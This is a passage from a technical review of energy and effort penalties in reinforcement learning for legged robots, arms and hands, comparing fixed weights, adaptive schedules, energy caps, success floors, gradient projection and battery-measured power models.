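*Visual Dexterity* (2022) includes an experiment that varied only the weight of the energy penalty for a hand that reorients objects. Learning slowed as the weight rose. The experiment used one object and did not vary the physics, and slower learning does not show whether the final movement was better.

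### Arms that reach and carry

Fu, Cheng and Pathak (2022), in *Deep Whole-Body Control*, mounted a six-joint arm on a Go1 and trained one policy to control all eighteen joints. The energy penalties are different for the two parts of the body:

- arm: 0.004 · Σ |τⱼq̇ⱼ|
- legs: 0.00005 · Σ |τⱼq̇ⱼ|²

Squaring the power of each leg joint encourages the legs to share the work evenly, but it also penalizes small amounts of leg power very little. At 10 watts, the penalty per step is 0.04 points for an arm joint and 0.005 for a leg joint, and the two are equal only at 80 watts. Other things being equal, the robot scores higher by bending its legs than by swinging its arm hard.

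The robot learned to pitch and roll its body to help the arm. The single policy increased the space the arm could reach from 0.58 to 0.82 cubic metres and cut the error in the gripper's pose by about a third, compared with separate policies for the arm and legs, while using almost the same energy. Fu, Cheng and Pathak credit this to training both parts on the combined reward. They did not train the robot without the energy terms, so the experiment shows that coordination lets a robot achieve more with its energy, but it does not show what the penalty contributed. One comparison policy used little energy under difficult conditions because it mostly stood still, a problem also seen in robots trained to walk.

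Deniz and colleagues trained the G1's seven-joint left arm to reach random targets, as a step toward picking apples. The reward penalizes squared torque with a weight of 0.00005 and gives a bonus of 700 for reaching the target. An arm that applied 20 N·m at one joint for the whole three-second episode would lose only 6 points.

In simulation, the policy reached 69.9% of 1,000 targets and used an average of 98 joules when it succeeded. A minimum-jerk movement, of the kind once proposed for human reaching, reached every target and used 22 joules. The comparison somewhat favors the minimum-jerk method, which was given the joint angles at the target, while the policy was given only the target hand position. But the policy's mean squared jerk was also about 65,000 times as high, so the torque penalty, at this weight, did not produce anything like a human reach.

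On the real G1, all 30 reaches ended within 4 cm and 8.6° of the target, and the researchers had checked that the arm could reach every target. Their power model gave an average energy use of 72 joules. Deniz and colleagues attribute the lower figure mainly to softer joint control and easier targets. In a more realistic simulator, raising the joint stiffness from 30 to 400 increased the same policy's energy use from 231 to 1,025 joules.

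Most robot arms now learn from demonstrations instead of a reward. *Energy-Regularized Imitation Learning for Force- and Work-Aware Robotic Manipulation* (Otani, Taketsugu and Ukita, 2026) added an effort penalty to this kind of training. The researchers started with a policy that could already do 12 simulated tasks, such as opening a drawer and stacking blocks. They trained a second network to predict the mechanical work each of the policy's actions would take, then continued training the policy on the demonstrations with the predicted work as a penalty. Average work fell from 208.8 to 204.4 joules, or 2.1%, and the success rate rose from 86.2% to 86.9%.

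Nearly four fifths of that saving came from one task, fitting shapes into a sorter. The other eleven tasks together saved about 0.5%, and four of them took slightly more work than before. Even the sorter result is uncertain, because the averages count only successful attempts and the new policy succeeded more often. The measure multiplies torque by the angle a joint turns, so it leaves out the effort of gripping something without moving.

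The evidence on effort penalties is much thinner for arms and hands than for walking. Peri and colleagues cut energy use by 64% on simulated locomotion benchmarks while keeping task performance about the same. Kordos and colleagues trained twelve robots with an energy penalty and twelve without it, then tested both kinds of policy on hardware. None of the three arm studies includes a comparable test. Fu, Cheng and Pathak never removed the penalty, Deniz and colleagues give results for only one version of the reward, and Otani and colleagues tested only in simulation. The arm studies also lack a shared measure like cost of transport. They report the total energy of arm and legs, joules per reach or work per successful task, and none of these allows a fair comparison between different robots and objects.

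### Learning not to touch

Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a robot hand to touch things gently. Their penalty applies to impact, m, which they define as the increase in force on a fingertip from one step to the next. For one fingertip it is

m / (1 + e^(−2(m − 2)))

with m in newtons. A sudden increase of 5 newtons costs about 5 points. Building up the same force in five steps of 1 newton costs 0.6 in total, and at 20 steps a second that takes only a quarter of a second. A steady squeeze is free, so this penalty differs from one on torque.

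Huang, Zambelli and colleagues trained a simulated Shadow Hand, a five-fingered hand with 20 motors, to press a block with more than 5 newtons. The hand received a reward of 1 for doing so and a penalty for hard contact. After the penalty, a gentle press earns about 0.4 points, while never touching the block earns nothing. Yet the hand reliably learned to avoid all contact. An untrained hand hits things hard and loses points each time, long before it discovers that pressing the block earns any, so it first learns to avoid contact. From then on it never touches the block and cannot learn that a gentle press earns points.

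The remedy was a curiosity bonus. Five small networks learn to predict the penalty for each action, and the hand earns extra reward when the actual penalty differs from their predictions. The bonus applies only when there is some impact and shrinks as the impact gets harder, so it encourages light touches. With the bonus, the hand learned as fast as one trained without a penalty, and with much lower impacts. A more general curiosity bonus, based on how the hand and its surroundings move, did not work. It led the hand into unusual poses but seldom to the block.

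In a harder version, an impact above 3 newtons "broke" the block, which ended the episode and subtracted 0.5 points, while success earned 5. Even hands trained on the task reward alone failed here, because they broke the block a few times and then avoided it. A robot can therefore learn to avoid contact from any loss of points that comes before its first success, not only from a penalty on force. On a real Shadow Hand, with three runs of each method, only the hand with the curiosity bonus learned both tasks consistently. Pressing a block is a very simple task, though, and the researchers left more complex ones to future work.

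Avoidance can also appear in a policy that can already perform its task. Otani and colleagues found that too heavy an energy weight reduced success, particularly in inserting parts and moving hinged objects, because the policy could lower its predicted work by avoiding firm contact. Sometimes engineers want less contact. In *Visual Dexterity*, a penalty on touching the table raised the success rate for turning an object in the air from 4.1% to 87%.

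Recent studies use several methods to keep a force penalty from discouraging necessary contact. *HydroShear* (2026) adds its contact penalty only when it fine-tunes a policy, and reduces the penalty once the part is centered over its hole, so that pushing it in incurs little penalty. In *Grip, Trace, Write*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a robot hand to write with a pen it holds freely. The policy first learned to grip the pen and copy demonstrations, then trained on a reward for ink, force, time and keeping hold of the pen. It began this last stage already touching the paper, and learned to control force better than a policy that had only copied the demonstrations.

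*Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (2026) penalizes contact force only as it nears a set limit. According to the paper, this penalty does not guarantee that the force stays below the limit, which matters most for robots that work near people.

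## Cutting effort without giving up the task

A fixed weight on effort works only within a certain range. If the weight is too low, the robot wastes energy, and if it is too high, the robot neglects the task. Engineers do not know this range before training, so some research groups change the weight during training. Others replace it with a limit on energy or a required level of performance.

### When standing still scores best

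Under the reward that Fu and colleagues gave their A1 robot, standing still scores 0 when the target speed is 0.375 m/s, the lowest they used, because the bonus of 7.5 points per step for staying upright cancels the penalty for missing the target. In simulation, the robot walked at 0.353 m/s and lost 0.44 points per step for being slightly slow. If the paper's energy figure of 30.7 per metre is in joules, the robot used 10.8 watts and lost another 0.43 points. Walking would then score about 6.6 points per step.

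At any speed v up to the target, the speed terms and the bonus add up to 20v. Leaving out sideways drift and turning, the score is

r = v · (20 − λe)

where λ is the weight on energy and e the energy used per metre. Once λe exceeds 20, every step forward loses points and standing still scores best. For the walk, that happens at λ = 0.65, about 16 times the 0.04 that Fu and colleagues used.

The margin is much smaller at higher speeds. Suppose the target is 1.5 m/s and the robot can use any of the paper's three gaits, each at its published speed and energy use. The formula then gives these results.

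| Weight on energy | Behavior with the highest score |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Bounce at 1.44 m/s |
| 0.10 to 0.42 | Trot at 0.97 m/s |
| 0.42 to 0.65 | Walk at 0.35 m/s |
| Above 0.65 | Stand still |

When the penalty weight is a little more than two and a half times the published value, the robot earns more reward by trotting at two thirds of the commanded speed than at the full speed. Peri and colleagues' simulated dog, which crawled when it should have run, probably slowed down for the same reason.

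The weight on the energy penalty, λ, can be low enough for walking to score best and still too high for the robot to learn to walk. At λ = 0.04, a moving robot outscores a motionless one only if it uses less than 500 joules per metre. An untrained robot that thrashes about at 200 watts would have to travel faster than 0.4 m/s to do so, which may be why the A1 first learned to stand still. It could still learn to walk from there, because even a clumsy shuffle that used 400 joules per metre scored more than standing. At λ = 0.4, the limit would be 50 joules per metre, close to the 41 used by the finished trot, and an untrained robot would almost never take a step that raised its score.

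Robots also stop for reasons unrelated to effort. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) reports that a policy trained from scratch on stepping stones and balance beams tends to halt in front of the obstacle because continuing risks a fall. To counter this, the paper adds a bonus for any forward speed within a band around the commanded speed.

### Raising the weight during training

The simplest remedy is to start with a small penalty and increase it:

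λ_k = λ_final · min(1, k/K)

where k is the current round of training and K the round at which the weight reaches its final value. Early on, the robot can move clumsily without losing much. Kordos and colleagues raised their energy weight in this gradual way, and *Shape Your Body* (2026) uses a coefficient between 0 and 1 in a reward with 19 penalties, including one on torque.

A time-based schedule can raise the penalty before the robot is ready. *GeCCo* (2025), which trains legged robots to step on chosen spots, ties the schedule to performance instead. A robot moves up a level if it completes at least ten stages of its task in an episode, and down a level if it completes fewer than five. The level determines the roughness of the terrain and the weight of some penalties.

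Another way to protect early learning is to stop the total reward from going below zero, as *Learning a Vision-Based Footstep Planner for Hierarchical Walking Control* (2025) does for the two-legged robot Cassie. This keeps large penalties from destabilizing training. The drawback is that once the total reaches zero, using more torque no longer lowers the reward.

Neither a schedule nor a limit at zero changes which behavior scores best under the final weight. If Fu and colleagues had raised λ slowly to 0.8, their robot might have learned to walk and then gradually stopped walking.

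Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of natural and robust bipedal walking*, deal with this by letting the weight fall as well as rise. This is the journal version of their study of human models driven by muscles. A weight that gave economical walking late in training made learning collapse if they applied it from the start. They suspect that the penalty pushed the muscles toward doing nothing before the model had earned anything for walking. Their program therefore adjusts the weight after each episode:

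1. It updates a running average of the reward for speed, leaving out effort and pain.
2. If the average has been above a threshold for some time, it raises the effort weight by a small step.
3. If the average has only recently passed the threshold, it leaves the weight alone and makes future steps smaller.
4. If the average is below the threshold, it lowers the weight by one step.

The simpler models needed only one or two reductions in step size per run. With the complex models, learning collapsed many times before the steps were small enough. Schumacher and colleagues also found that the models learned low-effort movement only after the effort weight had stayed high for many rounds.

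The study compared the full reward with versions that lacked the adaptive term, all effort terms, or everything except the reward for speed, using ten runs of each. The full reward produced the most human-like walking and the lowest muscle activity. But the detailed comparison with people used the most human-like policy from all runs and all stages of training, so a typical run would do worse. This matters most for the model with 80 muscles, whose results varied widely between runs.

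The threshold is roughly a required level of performance, since the weight keeps rising until performance suffers. But there is no proof that the process finds the least effort that meets the threshold. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the method as a heuristic and notes that a policy can trivially minimize effort by not acting.

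### A floor on task performance

A success floor makes the required level explicit. The engineer specifies how well the robot must do the task, and training looks for the policy that meets this requirement with the least effort. Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, write the problem as

minimize J_effort, subject to J_task ≥ F

where J_effort and J_task are the expected effort and task reward over time and F is the floor. They solve it with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that the program adjusts by itself. The policy learns to maximize

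μ · (J_task − F) − J_effort

while the program moves the multiplier μ the other way. If the robot falls short of the floor, μ rises and the task counts for more. If the robot exceeds the floor, μ falls and saving effort counts for more. The multiplier starts at its maximum, so the robot first learns the task almost without regard to effort, which avoids the problem of the robot that learns to stand still and never starts to walk.

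Bohez and colleagues tested this on a simulated Minitaur, a four-legged robot with two motors per leg, on rough ground. The task reward was forward speed and the cost was the motors' power. They first trained the robot with fixed weights and no upper limit on the reward for speed. At every weight they tried, it either stood still or ran at about 1.25 m/s, fast enough to reach the end of the course early. The formula for the A1 suggests a reason. If the energy used per metre hardly changes with speed, going faster either always raises the score or always lowers it, depending on the weight.

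They then gave the fixed weights a fairer chance by paying nothing extra for speed above the target. With a target of 0.5 m/s, averaged over four training runs, the results were:

| Training | Average speed | Power penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight 0.003 | 0 | 61 W |
| Fixed weight 0.001 | 0.63 m/s | 251 W |
| Fixed weight 0.0003 | 0.63 m/s | 333 W |
| Fixed weight 0.0001 | 0.76 m/s | 808 W |
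| Success floor | 0.55 m/s | 143 W |

The robot with the floor used 43% less power than the lowest-power fixed-weight robot that moved, partly because it didn't overshoot the target. The fixed weights were also spaced about a factor of three apart, so a weight between 0.001 and 0.003 might have done better, though finding it would have taken more training runs.

A minimum average speed can still allow uneven performance. A robot that stands still half the time and runs at 1 m/s the other half averages 0.5 m/s. With a single multiplier, the Minitaur swung between moving too slowly and too fast during training, although it eventually settled. Bohez and colleagues therefore trained a network to give each state its own multiplier. When the robot is too slow in one state, the weight on speed rises there without changing in states where it is fast enough. With these multipliers, the robot stayed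 closer to the target speed during training and used slightly less power.

Once a robot reaches the minimum task reward, nothing in the objective encourages it to do better. Bohez and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk with this minimum set at 0.9 out of a possible 1. It scored 0.90 in the second half of each episode, because slowing down was the easiest way to save effort. A humanoid trained on the benchmark's ordinary reward scored 0.99. In a standing task, where slowing down saves nothing, setting a minimum cut the control penalty by 80% with no loss of task reward.

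They also trained one policy to follow any speed up to 0.5 m/s, with a floor that changed with the commanded speed. At 0.5 m/s it met the floor with a power penalty of 361 watts, two and a half times the penalty for the robot trained only at that speed. When commanded to go 0.6 m/s, which was outside its training range, it reached only 0.56 m/s and the penalty rose to 774 watts. The robot sped up mainly by taking longer strides, and above its training speeds its legs began to collide, which adds to the penalty. The floor applies only to the training conditions, and outside them neither the speed nor the penalty was under control.

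All the effort results come from simulation. The one test on a real robot required an arm to reach a target while keeping a cube in its gripper visible to a camera at least 95% of the time, and it did not involve effort.

### Letting a second policy set the floor

An engineer who wants a robot to run as fast as possible does not know what speed to require. Mahankali, Lee and colleagues, in *Maximizing Quadruped Velocity by Minimizing Energy* (2024), get the floor from a second policy, trained at the same time on the task reward alone. The main policy has to match it:

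minimize J_effort(π), subject to J_task(π) = max J_task(π′)

Here π is the main policy and π′ is the one that ignores energy. In each round of training, both policies collect experience and the program compares their task rewards. The multiplier on the main policy's task reward rises if that policy is behind and falls if it is ahead. The true maximum on the right is unknown, so in practice the floor is the task reward π′ has achieved so far.

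Mahankali and colleagues trained a Go1 to run forward as fast as possible, with three runs of each method. In simulation, the peak speeds were 2.86 m/s with the moving floor, 2.12 m/s with no energy penalty, and between 1.37 and 1.64 m/s with eight fixed weights. The fixed penalties slowed the robot, as expected. The moving floor's higher speed is surprising because an extra objective cannot raise the highest speed a robot is capable of. Training on speed alone must have stopped short of the best running gait, and saving energy helped the search. Mahankali and colleagues think the changing weight may explain the difference.

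On a real Go1, the policy reached about 2.5 m/s and was still accelerating when the test ended. A policy with a fixed penalty reached about 1.5 m/s, much as it did in simulation. The faster policies trained without a penalty looked too dangerous to run on the robot.

The method did not always save energy. On flat ground, with commands up to 1 m/s, the robot followed the command better than any fixed-weight robot but used somewhat more energy per metre at low speeds than the robot with the tuned penalty. On ground with bumps of up to 15 cm, it used less energy than the tuned robot and followed the command better above 0.4 m/s. The method still required some tuning, as the researchers chose a starting weight of 0.005 for flat ground and 0.0002 for rough ground.

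### A cap on energy

An effort cap turns the problem around. The engineer sets an energy budget, and training looks for the best performance within it:

maximize J_task, subject to J_effort ≤ B

In *ECO*, Huang and colleagues applied this to walking with the small humanoid BRUCE. The policy maximizes J_task − λ(J_effort − B), and after each round the program updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + β · (J_effort − B))

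where β sets how fast it changes. The multiplier starts at zero and rises while the robot is over budget, and it can fall back to zero once the robot is under it. BRUCE therefore starts learning to walk before energy counts for much.

An energy budget has a physical meaning that a penalty weight lacks. The researchers allowed 60 joules per 24-second episode (2.5 watts) at 0.1 m/s, 70 joules at 0.15 m/s and 80 joules at 0.2 m/s. They chose the first figure by starting from the roughly 100 joules that a robot used with an ordinary reward, then trying budgets of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Sixty joules was the lowest budget at which the robot learned, within 1,500 rounds, to stay up about as long as it did with the ordinary reward. They report that a finer search can lower the budget to about 50 joules. The budget still needs tuning, but an engineer can relate each value to the robot's battery and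 test several values in parallel.

Over ten runs, energy use settled at the 60-joule cap, and the robot rarely fell. Final energy use was about the same for three values of β, each ten times the last. Of nine fixed penalties on the ordinary reward, from 0.001 to 0.1, the small ones saved little energy and the large ones made the robot fall.

In the paper's tests on the real BRUCE, model predictive control used about 6 times as much energy as the policy with the cap, and the policy with an ordinary penalty used 2.3 times as much. Those ratios come from the total energy in one run, while average power over ten runs gives 5.2 and 2.2. The three methods walked at nearly the same speed, partly because the researchers selected runs in which they did. In the Gazebo simulator, the policy with the ordinary penalty used only 33 to 48% more power than the one with the cap, so the cap's advantage over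 tuned penalties was much larger on hardware.

Training got worse when Huang and colleagues added further constraints on collisions between the legs, foot speed at contact and foot height. With all of these constraints in place, the robot fell much sooner. The researchers suggest that a humanoid, which often stands on one foot, has far fewer workable movements than a four-legged robot, so each constraint rules out a larger share of them.

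### Removing the part of the update that hurts the task

Peri and colleagues set neither a cap nor a floor. Their method, PEGrad, gives the task priority in every update of the policy network. Two critics estimate future task reward and future energy use separately, and each gives a gradient, the direction in which the network's parameters would have to change to make that objective worse. Call the task gradient g_R and the energy gradient g_E. The program first removes from g_E any part that lies along g_R:

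g_E⊥ = g_E − (g_R · g_E / g_R · g_R) g_R

It then moves the parameters against g_R + g_E⊥. If g_E⊥ is longer than g_R, the program first shrinks it to the same length.

Suppose the network has only two parameters, with g_R = (2, 0) and g_E = (−1, 3). Lowering the first parameter improves task performance, while raising the first and lowering the second reduces energy use. Adding the two gradients gives (1, 3), which halves the progress on the task. PEGrad removes the −1, leaving (0, 3), and shrinks that to (0, 2). The combined gradient is (2, 2), which keeps the full progress on the task and saves energy only through the second parameter.

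Moving at right angles to g_R protects the task reward only to first order, so a very small step leaves it unchanged but a larger one can lower it. Because of the length limit, the energy step also shrinks as the robot nears its best possible performance on the task, where g_R becomes small.

Peri and colleagues tested PEGrad on ten simulated tasks with a four-legged robot, a dog and a humanoid, using three runs per method. Their 64% average saving is in total torque, not joules, and is relative to training without a penalty. On the running task, PEGrad's dog ran with low torque instead of crawling. On four of the six tasks with the dog and the four-legged robot, PEGrad did better than every trade-off that the fixed weights offered. The humanoid learned to walk and run in fewer steps than with the benchmark's own reward, another sign that saving energy can help the search for a policy.

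A related method, PCGrad, removes the conflicting part only when the task and energy gradients point in opposing directions. Peri and colleagues adapted it to put the task first, but on the four humanoid tasks it received almost no reward because the robot used hardly any torque and fell over. They suspect that energy dominated because the method doesn't limit the length of the energy gradient.

They then trained policies in simulation to stand and walk, and ran them on a real Go2. The reward included a term for resembling recordings of the manufacturer's own controller. Without recordings, some policies moved in ways they considered unsafe for the robot. The table shows the current drawn from the battery, relative to the manufacturer's controller in each test. (The paper gives the currents in milliamperes, which is far too little for a walking robot, so only the ratios are useful.)

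| Controller | Standing | Walking at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's controller | 100% | 100% |
| Tuned torque penalty | 59% | 109% |
| PEGrad | 63% | 87% |

The policy trained with PEGrad drew about 20% less current than the one trained with the tuned penalty when walking, but slightly more when standing. A policy trained with no penalty took such large jumps that the researchers left it out of the walking test. Outdoors, PEGrad's advantage was about 25% on concrete and 8% on grass, based on two trials. These figures are less reliable because the robots sometimes walked more slowly than commanded in these trials.

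The saving on hardware is much smaller than the 64% in simulation, but the two figures have different baselines. The simulation saving was measured against a baseline with no penalty, while the hardware saving was measured against a penalty that the researchers had already tuned.

### What a cap or a floor guarantees

Each approach protects one thing and leaves another free to change:

| Approach | What the engineer sets | What training can give up |
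|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | How much task reward a unit of effort is worth | Either the task or the energy saving |
| Effort cap | An energy budget | The task |
| Success floor | A required level of performance | The energy saving |
| Gradient projection | Which objective comes first | The energy saving |

If a cap on mechanical power is too tight, the robot learns to stand still again, because standing still meets any cap. Huang and colleagues expect trouble on stairs, where a robot has to lift its feet higher than is economical on flat ground, and suggest loosening the cap when a camera or terrain classifier detects stairs. A floor on speed sets no upper limit on energy, so if the required speed is barely within reach, the robot may use almost any amount of energy to reach it, as the Minitaur did at 0.6 m/s. An engineer could impose both a cap and a floor, but there may be no policy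 that satisfies both.

In the studies here, both kinds of limit hold only on average. A 60-joule cap on expected energy allows a robot to use 40 joules in nine episodes out of ten and 240 in the tenth, even if 240 joules overheats a motor. Bohez and colleagues make the reward floor stricter by using a separate multiplier for each state, but the floor still applies to the reward expected from that state onward, so an unlucky attempt can fall below it. In some states, such as when it has just started from rest, a robot cannot meet a fixed floor.

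The average is also taken in the simulator where the robot trained. In Gazebo, BRUCE used 3.5 watts at a commanded 0.2 m/s, above its cap of 3.3 watts, although it walked slightly faster than commanded. The real robot averaged well below its 2.5-watt cap. If a battery or motor has a hard limit, a controller therefore still needs to enforce that limit while the robot runs, whatever the cap was in training.

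None of these studies compares a cap, a floor and gradient projection on the same robot. Each mainly shows that its own method beats fixed weights, by a margin that depends on how well the researchers tuned those weights. Peri and colleagues' Go2 experiment is the most useful case because the tuned penalty, which used one fixed weight for both tasks, did slightly better than PEGrad at standing and clearly worse at walking.

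## Whether the cost counted in training matches the energy the robot uses

An energy cap limits only what the training program counts as energy, and most programs count the mechanical work at the joints. The battery also supplies the energy lost to heat in the motor windings, friction in the gears, and the electronics that switch current to the motors, and it powers the computers and sensors. A policy that halves the counted energy can therefore fall well short of doubling how long the robot walks on a charge. Peri and colleagues checked their savings against the current a Go2 robot drew from its battery, but many studies report only the simulator's figure.

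### Lifting a load and lowering it again

Suppose a joint's motor applies 10 N·m of torque to lift a load through one radian (57 degrees), doing 10 joules of work. When it lowers the load through the same angle with the same torque, it does −10 joules of work, because the load drives the motor. Training costs differ in how they count this negative work.

| Treatment of braking | Work counted | Work plus winding heat |
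|---|---|---|
| Signed: braking cancels pushing | 0 J | 30 J |
| The robot recovers 30% of the braking energy | 7 J | 37 J |
| Positive work only | 10 J | 40 J |
| Absolute: braking counts like pushing | 20 J | 50 J |

The last column assumes that the lift and the lowering take half a second each. The training cost in *Feedback-Modulated Harmonic Policies for Quadruped Locomotion* (Jia, Roche and How, 2026) includes heat at 0.3 watts per squared newton-metre for a Go2, so 10 N·m produces 30 watts during both the lift and the lowering. In this example the heat exceeds the work, whichever way the work is counted.

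The energy formula that Fu and colleagues give for their A1 robot subtracts the work the motors absorb from the work they deliver. Over a full stride at steady speed on level ground, the robot's body ends with as much energy as it began with, so the total equals the energy lost to friction, slipping and foot impacts. Lowering these losses saves some energy. But the formula counts all the energy the motors absorb as recovered, and it leaves out the heat produced in the motor windings.

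Absolute power overstates the energy used, because a motor does not draw an extra 10 joules from the battery to absorb 10 joules from a falling load. Kordos and colleagues and Liang and colleagues use it, and *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) uses it for a legged robot with an arm. *Physical Imitation Learning* (2026) counts only positive work, on the grounds that the motors in current four-legged robots typically dissipate braking energy instead of recovering it.

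Some robots seem to recover braking energy and others don't. *Towards bridging the gap* (Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter, 2025) assumes that ANYmal recovers none and that two other robots, TYTAN and Minimal, recover 30%. *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (Ségas, Opra and colleagues, 2026) models the Go2's electrical power with signed joint power, so that all the braking energy returns to the robot's power supply. In *RAIBO2* (Lee, Youm and colleagues, 2025), a four-legged robot ran at 3 m/s on the level, up a 7° slope and down one. The net mechanical power of its motors was 79.5 watts on the level, 180.0 watts uphill and −28.0 watts downhill, where the motors generated more than they used. A robot of its weight gains potential energy at roughly 150 watts on such a climb, but the figure rose by only 100 watts, so the numbers are probably approximate.

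Energy can also pass from one motor to another without going back into the battery. In RAIBO2's trot, the front legs mostly brake and the rear legs mostly push. If the front legs absorb 50 watts while the rear legs deliver 80, a cost on the joints' summed power counts 30 watts, a cost on each joint's positive power counts 80, and a cost on each joint's absolute power counts 130.

### Heat in the windings

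Because current rises in proportion to torque, the heat in a motor's windings grows with the square of the torque. Take a joint with gear ratio r, whose motor gives k newton-metres per ampere and has windings of resistance R. The heat in watts is

P = τ² · R / (r²k²)

The heat a motor produces equals the squared-torque penalty when the penalty's weight is set from the physical properties of the hardware. For the hip of TYTAN, a 52 kg robot built at ETH Zurich, the published motor data give a weight of about 0.095 W/(N·m)². A torque of 20 N·m then produces 38 watts of heat, and 40 N·m produces 152 watts. A higher gear ratio cuts the heat sharply, but it makes the foot behave as if it were heavier, so each landing wastes more energy.

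Engineers who penalize both torque and power often set the balance between them by hand, and the combined penalty may not match the motor's energy use. *Locomotion analysis of a quadruped interacting with the lunar granular surface* (2026) trained a robot with a small penalty on squared torque and a power penalty that assumes no energy recovery. It calculated winding and gear losses only when analyzing the finished policy. *Guiding Energy-Efficient Locomotion through Impact Mitigation Rewards* (2025) computes cost of transport from torque times joint speed alone, so its reductions of up to 20% on flat ground are in mechanical work. The battery saving could be larger or smaller.

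Even a correct energy total can miss overheating in a single motor, which can stop the robot. A Go2 shuts down when any one motor reaches about 86 °C. Ségas and colleagues report that a stock Go2 walking at 1 m/s in a 27 °C room shut down after about two hours with charge left in the battery. A Go2 carrying 5 kg on its back under a learned policy that ignored heat lasted 19 minutes.

A motor's current temperature is a poor training signal because it changes slowly. An extra 10 watts of heat would eventually warm a motor by about 20 degrees, but it adds only about half a degree in 20 seconds, the length of a long episode. Ségas and colleagues therefore fitted a model of how heat moves through the robot and used it to predict the temperature each motor would settle at if the current gait continued. The training penalty falls mainly on the motors with the highest predicted temperatures. This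 penalty replaced those on joint power, on uneven power between joints and on body height, and the robot learned by itself to stand on straighter legs. With the same 5 kg load, it walked 10 km in 174 minutes before the battery ran down, and its hottest motor stayed 14 °C below the limit.

### An energy cost built from the motor's physics

Bjelonic and colleagues tried to bring the training cost close to the real losses. Their method, PACE (Precise Adaptation through Continuous Evolution), first corrects the simulator and then trains with a cost in watts:

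P_total = P_el + P_mech + P_pot

- P_el is the winding heat, from the formula above, summed over the joints.
- P_mech is torque times joint speed, summed over the joints. When the sum is negative, the program multiplies it by the recovery coefficient, which is 0.3 for TYTAN and 0 for ANYmal.
- P_pot is the weight of each part of the body times its upward speed. It averages zero over a stride on level ground. As printed, it adds a charge for climbing on top of the work the motors do to climb.

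The program then divides the total by 1 plus the square of the commanded speed, because losses grow roughly with the square of speed. This halves the penalty at 1 m/s and cuts it to a fifth at 2 m/s. Liang and colleagues divided power by speed for a similar reason. The reward has only four terms: a reward for following the commanded velocity, and penalties for energy, collisions and foot speed at touchdown. The energy and touchdown penalties start at zero and typically reach half their full weight after 500 rounds.

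The cost has no separate term for gear friction. The simulated motor needs extra torque to overcome friction, and that torque raises both P_el and P_mech, so the simulated friction has to be accurate. To measure it, the researchers hang the robot in the air and swing its joints back and forth at gradually rising frequencies for about 20 seconds, recording only the joint angles. They then run 4,096 simulated copies of the robot through the same commands, each with different guesses for 49 numbers: the inertia, damping, friction and angle offset of each of the twelve joints, and one delay for the whole robot. An evolutionary search repeatedly keeps the guesses that best reproduce the recorded angles and varies them. The search takes 10 to 24 hours on one graphics card.

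ANYmal's fitted damping was about 5 N·m for each radian per second of joint speed. A joint turning at 2 radians per second would therefore lose 20 watts to damping, a loss that a simulator without damping would leave out. An ANYmal policy trained without the fitted values failed on the physical robot within about three seconds of setting off.

### On the running track

Bjelonic and colleagues then walked two robots around a 400 m track on one battery charge each, at a commanded 1 m/s. ANYmal D, the newer version of ANYmal, covered 4,120 m in 82 minutes, and TYTAN covered 6,100 m in 104 minutes. To find out where the energy went, they also ran the batteries down once with the robot lying on the ground and its motor drives off, and once with the robot hanging from a crane and its drives on but producing no torque. The first test gives the power drawn by the computers and sensors, and the difference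 between the two gives the power drawn by the idle drives. They counted the rest of the energy used on the track as locomotion.

| Cost of transport | ANYmal C (earlier study) | ANYmal D | TYTAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Motor drives | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Locomotion | 1.12 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Total | 1.86 | 1.27 | 0.97 |

The paper's headline result, a 32% reduction in ANYmal's full cost of transport to 1.27, compares ANYmal D with the ANYmal C of the earlier study, not two policies on one robot. The runs were also at different temperatures, 10 °C for D and 26 °C for C, and winding resistance rises with temperature. The bracketed electronics and drive figures for C are the same as D's, so the researchers appear to have carried them over.

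Using the same idle cost of transport for both robots probably overstates the locomotion saving a little, because ANYmal C averaged 0.74 m/s and ANYmal D 0.85 m/s. If both draw the same power while idle, the slower ANYmal C uses more idle energy per metre, which raises its idle cost of transport from 0.74 to about 0.84. By that estimate, about a sixth of the 32% reduction in total cost of transport comes from covering the distance faster, and the locomotion part would still have fallen by nearly half.

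Bjelonic and colleagues attribute the saving to straighter knees. Because their simulator matched the robot, they didn't have to randomize the joint physics in training, and the policy could rely on a posture that would be risky if those physics were uncertain. Straight legs need less torque to carry the body, which lowers heat in the motor windings but leaves mechanical power almost unchanged. TYTAN's results support this explanation. The robot has more efficient drives and lighter legs than ANYmal D but can't fully straighten its knees, and it used only 11% less energy for locomotion.

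### A power model learned from the battery

Formulas for motor losses still leave out much of what happens between the battery and the joints. Nai, You and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Hard-to-Simulate Objectives for Quadruped Locomotion*, replaced the formula with measurements. They started from a policy that already walked on a real Go1 and repeated four steps:

1. Walk the robot and record the battery current 50 times a second, together with the torque and speed of each motor.
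2. Train a network to predict the current from the torques and speeds.
3. Continue training the policy in simulation, with the predicted current as the energy cost.
4. Test the six best policies on the robot, keep the best, and add the new recordings to the data.

Step 3 also limits how far the policy can change from its starting point, because the network's predictions are reliable only for gaits like those in its training data. Four rounds used 384,000 readings, a little over two hours of walking.

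For comparison, they continued training the same starting policy with an energy cost calculated by a formula, which adds each motor's winding heat to its signed mechanical power and counts the sum only if it is positive. They tried many settings, tested 24 of the resulting policies on the robot, as many as for their own method, and reported the best. Each finished policy then took turns with the starting policy on the same robot, switching every 80 seconds. The table gives the savings relative to the starting policy. Gross savings are based on all the energy the battery supplied, and net savings exclude what the robot draws with its motors idle.

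| Speed | Learned model, net | Learned model, gross | Formula, net | Formula, gross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 28.4% | 19.6% | 11.8% | 8.3% |
| 0.8 m/s | 27.0% | 20.3% | 6.2% | 4.5% |
| 1.1 m/s | 24.2% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 3.9% |

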